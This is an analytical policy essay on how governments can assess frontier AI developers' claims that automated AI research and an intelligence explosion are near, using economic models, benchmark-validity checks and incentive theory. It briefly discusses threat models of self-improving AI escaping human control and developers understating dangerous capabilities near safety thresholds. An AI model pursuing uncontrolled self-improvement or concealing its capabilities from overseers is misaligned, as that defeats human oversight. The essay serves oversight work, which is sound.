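# How governments should weigh AI developers' claims that much more powerful AI is imminent

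## What developers claim and why governments find it hard to judge

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems to help build the next ones. Several of them now say that AI will soon do most or perhaps all of this work, and that it could then improve much faster than it does today. If so, governments have little time to prepare for systems far more capable than any now on sale. But a government that acts on a mistaken claim may use money and authority on a problem that never comes, under rules that the companies helped to shape. Officials who advise on the matter usually cannot see the evidence, which is held by companies that make money when investors and customers believe them.

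### The terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. There are few frontier developers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, counted five for their interviews with 25 researchers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their list includes no Chinese companies, and a government may well want a longer one.

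Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and development (R&D) work that people used to do, such as coding, running experiments and choosing what to try. This work can be partly or fully automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing and fix bugs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. AI has advanced furthest in the engineering tasks, so a developer's report that AI writes most of its code can be true even if people still make nearly all the decisions about what to study.

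Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Developers disagree about how much of the loop AI must run before the phrase applies. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any AI contribution to improving models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. As a result, one company can appear to contradict itself. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 report, "We are not there yet". Both statements can be true, because Hubinger was including AI that only helps with the work, while the company was referring to full autonomy.

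An intelligence explosion happens when the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine.

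Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". Most later writers treat it as an open question, and the reason is easy to see once the mechanism is set out. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe AI systems as extra researchers. Better systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better systems again. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes more work. Economists express the balance between these two forces as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on *r*:

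- if *r* is below 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at the same rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI research. If *r* held at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the evidence on whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration is mixed. A single training run can also take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence on how much that would slow the acceleration.

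Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an older and looser term, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Nobody has settled which tasks count, whether the standard is an ordinary adult or an expert, or whether doing well on tests is enough without doing well in a job. Two experts can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. A claim about automated AI research is easier to work with because it concerns one kind of work in a handful of companies. Public discussion has also shifted from AGI towards AI that improves itself. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the term "recursive self-improvement" quickly became popular on social media after Anthropic's June report.

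Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that AI research is only one such use, but it matters most here.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a plan to build a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run research projects by March 2028, The Decoder reported at the time. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) explained that the planned researcher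 would set its own research questions.

OpenAI has kept the date of March 2028, but its claims about what AI will do by then have varied. In the September statement it aims for a researcher "that can work under human supervision". Elsewhere it says it believes internally that by March 2028 AI "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside its own staff. This milder claim might come true without an autonomous researcher, because AI could do a significant fraction of the research while people made every important decision. OpenAI also adds reservations that headlines tend to omit. It says that people still set its research priorities, that it expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, and that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

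Anthropic published its main statement, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark argue that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this trend, given enough computing power, points to a system that could design and develop its own successor. They call this outcome "not inevitable" but say it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Much of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own figures, for example that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code.

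Favaro and Clark sketch three futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, the trend stalls because more computing power and data cannot produce the judgement that makes a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. They think the evidence points towards this one. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they consider plausible if AI also acquires the human talent for new ideas. They identify choosing goals as the obstacle. Claude could already match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it lagged well behind them in deciding which problems were worth the effort.

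The Anthropic report gives no date or probability for full recursive self-improvement. The figure often cited with it comes from Clark (2026), *Automating AI Research*, an issue of Clark's personal newsletter published a month earlier. He put the chance at "60%+" that AI research with no human involvement, meaning a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", would exist by the end of 2028. If pressed for a 2027 figure, he would say 30%, and he went no higher because AI had not yet, as of May 2026, shown the kind of creativity he thought the work required. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he was giving his own view, based mainly on public information. Writing "Anthropic puts the chance at 60%" in a briefing would therefore misattribute the forecast. It may also mislead readers about what he forecast, since he did not estimate how much faster AI would improve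 afterwards.

Many employees share the executives' belief. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. One premise of the letter is that the companies are close to fully automating the research. IFP, the think tank that employs the analysts, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, and treated how much this would accelerate AI development as a separate question. Separating the two seems right, because evidence that AI does more of the research is much easier to find than evidence that the research is producing better AI sooner.

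### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Some of the evidence is public. Clark's essay relies on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The best score on its hardest tasks was about 21.5% in September 2024. In December 2025, after a score of 95.5%, one of the test's creators declared it solved. In PostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve small models by training them further. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human experts had made. A government with a competent laboratory can rerun tests like these instead of taking a company's word for the results.

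Governments cannot tell from outside whether research inside a company has sped up by a tenth or by a factor of ten. The speed-up depends on which tasks staff hand over to AI, how much of the output they have to redo, and what slows them down once the coding is quick. Anthropic agrees that only direct evidence from within AI companies can show the effect. Governments mostly receive such evidence when a company chooses to publish it, and Toner and colleagues describe outside knowledge as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Even an invited outsider may have to leave evidence out of its report. When the evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying, according to Salvaggio, that it might help competitors.

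The products that a ministry can buy and test may become a worse guide to what developers have. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy argued that a released model also helps competitors, and that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Others said that companies need revenue and so cannot hold back their best product for long. The sample is small and includes some people who had already written on the subject, and the interviews date from August and September 2025.

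The developers who hold the evidence also have a financial interest in how others interpret it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the June report came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. By November, according to Salvaggio, it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company whose product is about to transform its own industry is worth more than one that sells a good coding assistant. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that Anthropic's code figures suggest the technology is helpful but not a "great leap", and he doubted that the company's call for the option of a pause was genuine.

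Developers have an incentive to make this claim, but that does not settle whether it is true. A company with a true and alarming discovery would have the same reasons to publish it before a share sale. Warnings that AI may escape human control also invite regulation, which a company has little reason to seek unless it expects to do well under the rules or believes what it says. Private conversations convinced Toner and colleagues that the heavy use of AI within these companies was "not merely marketing hype", though some of those conversations were with the companies' own staff.

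Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, it may be too late to act. This is an argument against waiting for better evidence, though an official might reasonably want to. Pachocki and Clark co-wrote the paper, so the argument comes partly from interested parties, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a number of other academics also signed it. The same argument could be made about any sufficiently fast disaster, however far-fetched, so it carries weight only if the developers' claim is reasonably likely to be true in the first place.

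Waiting may not bring proof either. Participants in the Georgetown workshop who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's best evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a limit on the models' intelligence, while the others saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw momentum, while the doubters replied that the easy tasks always go first.

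### Why neither belief nor dismissal will do

Governments should not believe developers by default, if only because it is unclear what they would be believing. OpenAI's supervised researcher, Anthropic's three futures and Clark's 60% are claims about different things, and none is a forecast that an intelligence explosion will happen by a given date. Informed people also disagree. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers, and remark that AI has a reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises.

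Governments have more often dismissed these claims. Transformer reports that talk of self-improving AI in Washington or Westminster tends to draw chuckles and jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The usual argument for dismissal, that nobody outside the companies has seen the acceleration, is weak if developers keep their best systems and data to themselves, because outsiders would then see little whether or not it was happening.

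The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The dilemma has no general solution, but advisers can usually learn more from a particular claim than the words "uncertain" and "urgent" suggest.

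Assessing a developer's claim works best in a certain order. The first step is to write the claim down precisely enough that two people who disagree about it would agree on what would prove it wrong. The second is to decide how much weight the statement deserves, given what the company gains from it and how accurate earlier predictions by developers and outside forecasters have been. The company's own figures are worth examining only after these steps, when the adviser knows which figures bear on the claim and which merely sound impressive. Reports by assessors whom the companies have let in, and tests by governments and independent researchers, can confirm or correct those figures. The last step is to compare the harm of acting too early with the harm of acting too late, and to choose a response that the current evidence can justify and that the government can strengthen or drop as more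 evidence arrives. The experience of governments that have already faced such claims helps with this step.

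## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The statement includes a date but does not specify what the system would have to do, or who would decide whether it had done it. If a minister asked in April 2028 whether the goal had been met, the company could say yes and a critic could say no, and both could be honest. To prevent this, an adviser can turn the statement into a yes-or-no question with a date, a measure for deciding the answer, and a judge other than the company.

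Some statements have none of these. In a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki predicted that in a few years the speed of AI progress would depend mainly on research done by AI. It is hard to think of a result that would prove them wrong, because "a few years" has no definite end and they do not explain how to tell whether AI's research is the main influence on the speed.

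It matters who judges a claim, because developers usually judge their own, as OpenAI did with its research intern, and an outsider may read the same evidence differently. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The risk may still have been low, but a government that had read only Anthropic's report would have thought the argument stronger than it was.

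### Does the test match the claim?

The measure is the hardest part to get right. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University, reduces the problem to asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide separates what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

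Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only about 65%. Some developers have cited high scores on it as proof of graduate-level "scientific reasoning". Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims that someone might base on such a score:

- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA mostly supports this.
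- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences. This needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions.
- The model has a general ability to reason. GPQA largely fails to support this, since it contains no logical puzzles or philosophical arguments and nobody has shown that scores on it track other tests of reasoning.

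The gradings are matters of judgement, but the method can be applied to other tests. It involves checking whether a test covers all the relevant cases, agrees with an accepted standard, measures the intended ability rather than skill at taking tests, and holds up in other settings. It also involves considering what happens when people act on the score. A coding benchmark offered as proof of automated AI research would fail on coverage alone, because it leaves out the choice of what to study.

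The guide mainly covers what a model can do today. Developers also make claims about how using the model affects a whole company's research, and test scores cannot show whether those claims are true.

### Four claims that people run together

Public statements about automated AI research tend to slide between four claims:

1. AI writes most of the code.
2. AI makes researchers more productive.
3. AI progress has sped up as a result.
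4. The speed-up will sustain itself.

A company can prove the claim about code from its own records, provided it says whether it counts all code or only code that staff accepted, and whether a line still counts as AI-written after a person has corrected it. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much time it saves. If engineers spend as long checking the AI's code as they used to spend writing their own, AI can write nearly all of it without saving any time. Coding is also only part of the job. If a researcher spends 40% of the week coding, an AI that did all of it instantly would raise the researcher's output by only about two-thirds.

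Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per person. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate what this meant for research, and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, a large effect but far less than eightfold. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

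Evidence that AI makes researchers more productive has so far come mostly from asking them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, because questions about speed can mislead. An elaborate chart that someone builds in ten minutes with AI might have taken two days without it, but nobody would have spent two days making it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's respondents estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while an Anthropic document on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the sizes hard to interpret. They would prefer a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the more capable AI.

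Even a large gain in each researcher's productivity may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because faster coders can end up waiting for the same chips. OpenAI points out that as automation spreads, the hardest tasks to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become the new bottlenecks.

To show that progress has sped up because of AI, a company needs a measure of pace, an earlier period to compare with, and a way to rule out other causes. One common measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of efficiency growth for the whole of model development, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. Measured in doublings, the second pace is nearly twice the first. An analyst who used the first method for the past and the second for the present could therefore conclude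 that progress had almost doubled in speed when its pace had not changed. It is also hard to separate the causes. OpenAI's researchers have each run more experiments as coding agents spread, but the company says its computing power also grew significantly. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, as Salvaggio summarises it, METR gives separate answers on how much faster progress has become and how much of the change is due to AI.

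A real speed-up caused by AI may still happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels now achieve 50% of what the hardware allows, AI can at most double their efficiency, and then that source of progress is used up. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. No company is likely to freeze its hiring and chip purchases to test this, so evidence that an acceleration is self-sustaining has to come from models of how research works.

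### When a speed-up sustains itself

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop takes off when gains in AI's research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. No particular level of intelligence marks that point, and AI may not reach it even when it can do all the research.

The returns to research effort, *r*, express this balance. If doubling the research effort doubles the quality of AI software, *r* is 1. If it quadruples the quality, *r* is 2. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

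d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the research effort. The exponent *λ* is large if extra researchers add a lot, and *β* is large if new ideas quickly become harder to find. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*. Once AI does all the research, better software means a larger AI workforce, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *r* is below 1, that exponent is negative and progress fades. If *r* equals 1, the exponent is zero and progress keeps its pace. If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates.

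Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three fields, which gives 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is by then more than ten times as fast as at the start, which gives their figure of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half.

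The estimates of *r* are much less certain than the range of 1.2 to 1.9 suggests, because that range covers only the central estimates. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which the speed-up would fade. The estimates come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill had no direct record of research effort, so they used the number of papers published in each field. This count misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume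 that the rate was constant.

Estimates of *r* may be too high because computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some gains attributed to better software may have needed more chips. Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most of them, for instance, exclude improvements made after a model's main training. The approach also assumes that a model twice as good is worth twice as many researchers, which nobody has tested.

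Whether a calculation accounts for computing power makes the biggest difference, and the calculation of a tenfold speed-up does not. Ho and Whitfill tried a standard alternative in which research needs both people and chips, and extra researchers achieve less if the number of chips stays the same. They estimate that chips account for about two-thirds of the effect, which cuts every value of *r* to a third of its original size. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the speed-up fades. An adviser who hears that *r* is above 1 should therefore ask whether the figure allows for computing power.

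Chan's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works for Anthropic. The estimates come from outside the companies, and Chan and colleagues state most of the estimates' weaknesses. But the wide intervals are in an endnote and the tenfold speed-up is in the main text, so a minister is more likely to hear about the speed-up.

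Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, even though AI does only part of the research. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, a tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For those seven points to bring about the next tripling, each has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Based on what engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. So the acceleration would not yet sustain itself, although the gain per point has been rising.

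This answer could easily change. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the threshold drops to about 7% and AI has already passed it. If research effort has more than tripled each year, as OpenAI's rapidly increasing use of AI for coding suggests, the threshold is higher. A note by METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. A fair summary for a minister would be "Not yet, on the best rough estimate".

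### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions, of which only diminishing returns are already part of *r*. A sceptic who accepts an estimate of *r* above 1 and then objects that ideas get harder to find has therefore counted the same difficulty twice.

A million AI researchers with too few chips for their experiments would spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace chips. In one version of their model, labour replaces chips fairly well, but in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, it replaces them so poorly that a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers already predict the behaviour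 of large models from small ones, but it is unclear how far such predictions can go. The companies could help to settle whether useful experiments must grow in this way by publishing how large theirs are.

Tasks that resist automation could slow down everything else. Davidson and colleagues, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in theory overcome this, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Judgement may be one of them. Salvaggio describes a study from summer 2026 in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again.

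Some processes, such as long training runs, take months. But in the calculation that leads to a tenfold speed-up, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. For the later doublings to happen on schedule, developers would have to improve existing models repeatedly without retraining them from the beginning, or make training much shorter. Both are possible in principle, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

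### Rewriting "an automated AI researcher by March 2028"

OpenAI's target is a claim about what an AI system will be able to do, so its wording is the place to start. When the company announced it in October 2025, the researcher was to be a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. By September 2026 it was to work "under human supervision". An adviser has to choose between the two or ask about each separately. This version follows the original wording:

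*On 31 March 2028, does OpenAI have an AI system that can take 20 new research questions in machine learning, each about three months' work for an experienced researcher, and answer at least 10 of them as well as experienced researchers do, at no greater cost and with no human help once it has the question?*

Three months is a demanding but fair reading of "larger research projects". OpenAI's intern already handles some tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and Chan and colleagues note that if recent trends continue, AI would be able to handle tasks of several months by mid-2028. The limit on cost keeps the company from passing by spending very large sums on each answer. Cunningham and colleagues also include equal cost in their definition of research that AI can automate.

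The rule against human help needs the most careful drafting. OpenAI reports that in the six months to July 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Under the rule, staff could approve spending and stop the system for safety reasons, but they could not suggest ideas or correct mistakes. A second version of the question, matching OpenAI's later wording, might allow a supervisor one hour of comments a week. If OpenAI passed only one version, the government would know which of the two promises the company had kept.

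A government could appoint a panel to judge the claim, with members who have no financial stake in OpenAI or its rivals. The panel could take its questions from finished but unpublished papers, as in the study that Salvaggio describes, so that the system could not have seen the answers in training. Reviewers would grade the AI's reports alongside those of human researchers without knowing which were which, and the panel would publish the result by 30 June 2028.

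If OpenAI refuses to let the panel test its internal systems, the panel could run the test on the best model the company sells. A pass would settle the question. If the model fails, the panel should report "not shown" instead of "no", because OpenAI might have something better in-house.

Another adviser might choose 30 questions, or six-month projects. The exact numbers matter less than setting them before anyone knows the result. Sending the draft to OpenAI early and inviting changes would be sensible. If the company thinks the test is unfair, it can propose another. If it will not name any result that would count as missing the target, the minister should know that.

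A pass would show only that AI can do this kind of research. Whether progress has sped up is a separate question. The government could ask, for example, whether algorithmic efficiency grew at least twice as fast in 2027 as in 2024, using the same method for both years and estimating how much of the change came from AI. Judging whether the speed-up can sustain itself requires figures that companies have not published, above all how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. As an easy substitute for some of these figures, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If the managers say that twice the researchers would barely help without more chips, a vast AI workforce would run into the same limit.

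## How much a claim from an interested source should count

An interested source gains or loses depending on whether the listener believes its claim. Every frontier developer is an interested source when it talks about its own AI. Its claim can still be informative, but how informative depends on what the developer would have said if the claim were false. To judge that, an adviser needs to know what the developer stood to gain.

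### What developers gain by overstating and by understating

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how much money is at stake. On 19 November 2026 the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record of about $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion. The valuation fell by about $260 billion that day, although Anthropic's technology had not changed. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that the net worth of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion. Amodei and the other founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though nothing obliges them to.

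Investors who pay high prices for shares in AI companies are mostly paying for future profits, so those prices depend heavily on what they believe AI will do in a few years. A company that seems close to automating its own research can also hire more easily, because ambitious researchers want to work where breakthroughs happen. Customers prefer a supplier that will not fall behind. And a government that thinks a company is building the most important technology of the century may offer it electricity, contracts and a part in writing the rules.

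Developers can also gain by understating what their models can do. Most have published safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. A company whose model is near such a threshold has a reason to interpret test results as falling just below it, since the safeguards cost money and may delay a release. Admitting to a dangerous ability can also bring regulation and public alarm. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in September 2026, and that AI stocks fell that week.

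So one company's statements may be biased in opposite directions in different documents. Anthropic's February risk report was reassuring about automated research, while its June report was alarming. The two are compatible, because one is about existing models and the other about future ones, but each also served the company's interests in the context where it appeared. An adviser should therefore find out who a statement was meant for before deciding which way to correct for bias.

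The setting also affects how much a warning should count. Anthropic's filing for the listing contains 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States have to describe the risks to investors, who can sue if an important one is missing, so companies have little reason to leave one out. The length of the list is therefore better explained by securities law than by the dangers of AI.

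### The charge that it is all hype

Some critics conclude that governments should disregard the companies' predictions. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that talk of imminent AGI sustains investment in chips and data centres and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing AI does. It thinks warnings of human extinction have much the same effect, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and encourage a race with China. As a precedent, it cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a billion-dollar US government programme that sought broad advances in AI and failed even by its own standards.

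*AGI Hype* explains how AI companies might benefit from the rules that governments adopt in response to their claims. It compares the effects of policies aimed at AGI with those of policies aimed at ordinary AI products, both if AGI arrives and if it does not. If AGI arrives, the effects on the industry are unclear under either kind of policy. If it does not, policies aimed at products would restrict the companies, while policies aimed at AGI would let them sell ordinary AI with few limits. A self-interested company should therefore want officials to think about AGI.

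The argument assumes that rules for advanced AI would leave today's products alone, but some proposed rules would not. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for a government power to block their release. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and says that US states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. A company seeking favourable rules would usually want the opposite. However, large companies can afford testing more easily than small rivals can, and an essay is not binding. A ministry would learn more from the amendments that a company's lobbyists support.

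The critics have also cited expert opinion. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) relies on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was a good reason for doubt in early 2025, but it is a weaker one now because the survey predates the progress of 2026 and was about AGI, whereas the developers' current claims are about AI research.

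The prediction could be true even if the critique is right about the companies' motives. A reader of *AGI Hype* replied to the essay that someone who expects AGI soon has no reason to expect it later just because dishonest people would also say it is coming soon. The essay's author largely agreed, and wanted governments to weigh research from the whole field instead of starting from what Sam Altman says.

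How much a piece of evidence should change an official's view of a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a company would announce imminent breakthroughs in either case, the ratio is 1 and the announcement should change nothing. An official who becomes *more* doubtful because a company has promoted its own technology is treating the ratio as less than 1, which assumes that companies are less likely to announce breakthroughs when they are real. That may be true of some breakthroughs, but the official would need a reason to think so.

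Some warnings also go against the speaker's interests. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, two months before the listing, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Many of the employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI research presumably own shares that would lose value if development slowed. The resignation and the letter are good evidence that the concern is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is correct. Salvaggio notes that people who work on AGI are self-selected, since few would train for a career building something they thought impossible. One would therefore expect most of them to believe AGI is possible, whether or not it is.

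Scientists without a comparable stake share some of the concern, which is the best reply to the critics. Hinton and Bengio, for instance, signed the paper by Chan and colleagues on intelligence explosions. But that paper does not include OpenAI's date of March 2028 or anyone else's, so their signatures don't support any particular date. Interests other than money can also influence judgement. Organisations that warn about AI attract donors and attention when people are alarmed, and so do organisations that expose hype.

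### When talk is cheap

Economists have found that how much a listener can learn from an interested speaker depends on whether the speaker can lie freely, can withhold information but not lie, or must give something up to send the message.

Most predictions are cheap talk, meaning that a false one is as easy to make as a true one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) what such talk can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. Suppose a company's closeness to automated AI research lies on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the company always wants the government to act as if the value were 10 points higher than it is. If the government believed exact figures, a company at 50 would report 60. The government would learn to subtract 10, the company would start reporting 70, and soon the figures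 would mean nothing.

Vaguer messages can still be credible, which in this example means "below 30" or "above 30". A company at 20 would like the government to act as if it were at 30. If it says "above 30", the government will assume the middle of that range, 65, which is much higher than the company wants. If it says "below 30", the government will assume 15, which is closer to what it wants, so it tells the truth. But the government cannot tell a company at 31 from one at 99, because both say "above 30". If the company wants the government to overestimate by 25 points or more, no message is credible.

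In the model, the listener knows which way the speaker leans, and by how much. With AI developers that is often unclear, as the February and June statements show. Lying also has no consequences in the model, whereas a company that expects to deal with a ministry for ten years has a reputation to protect, and a false statement of fact in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. A forecast such as "within a few years" carries much less risk, because nobody can show that it was a lie. Governments can make misleading claims riskier by asking developers to put their claims in a checkable form and keeping the answers on file.

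### When silence is informative

Sometimes a company can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because an outsider could check what it discloses. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that withholding the information may then reveal that it is unfavorable to the company.

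Suppose four developers each know their own speed-up factor, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. The factors are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each developer wants investors to think its factor is high. If all four kept quiet, investors would assume the average, 2.5, so the developers at 3 and 4 would gain by publishing proof. Investors would then assume an average of 1.5 for the two silent developers, so the one at 2 would publish as well. The developer at 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, but investors could infer its factor from its silence.

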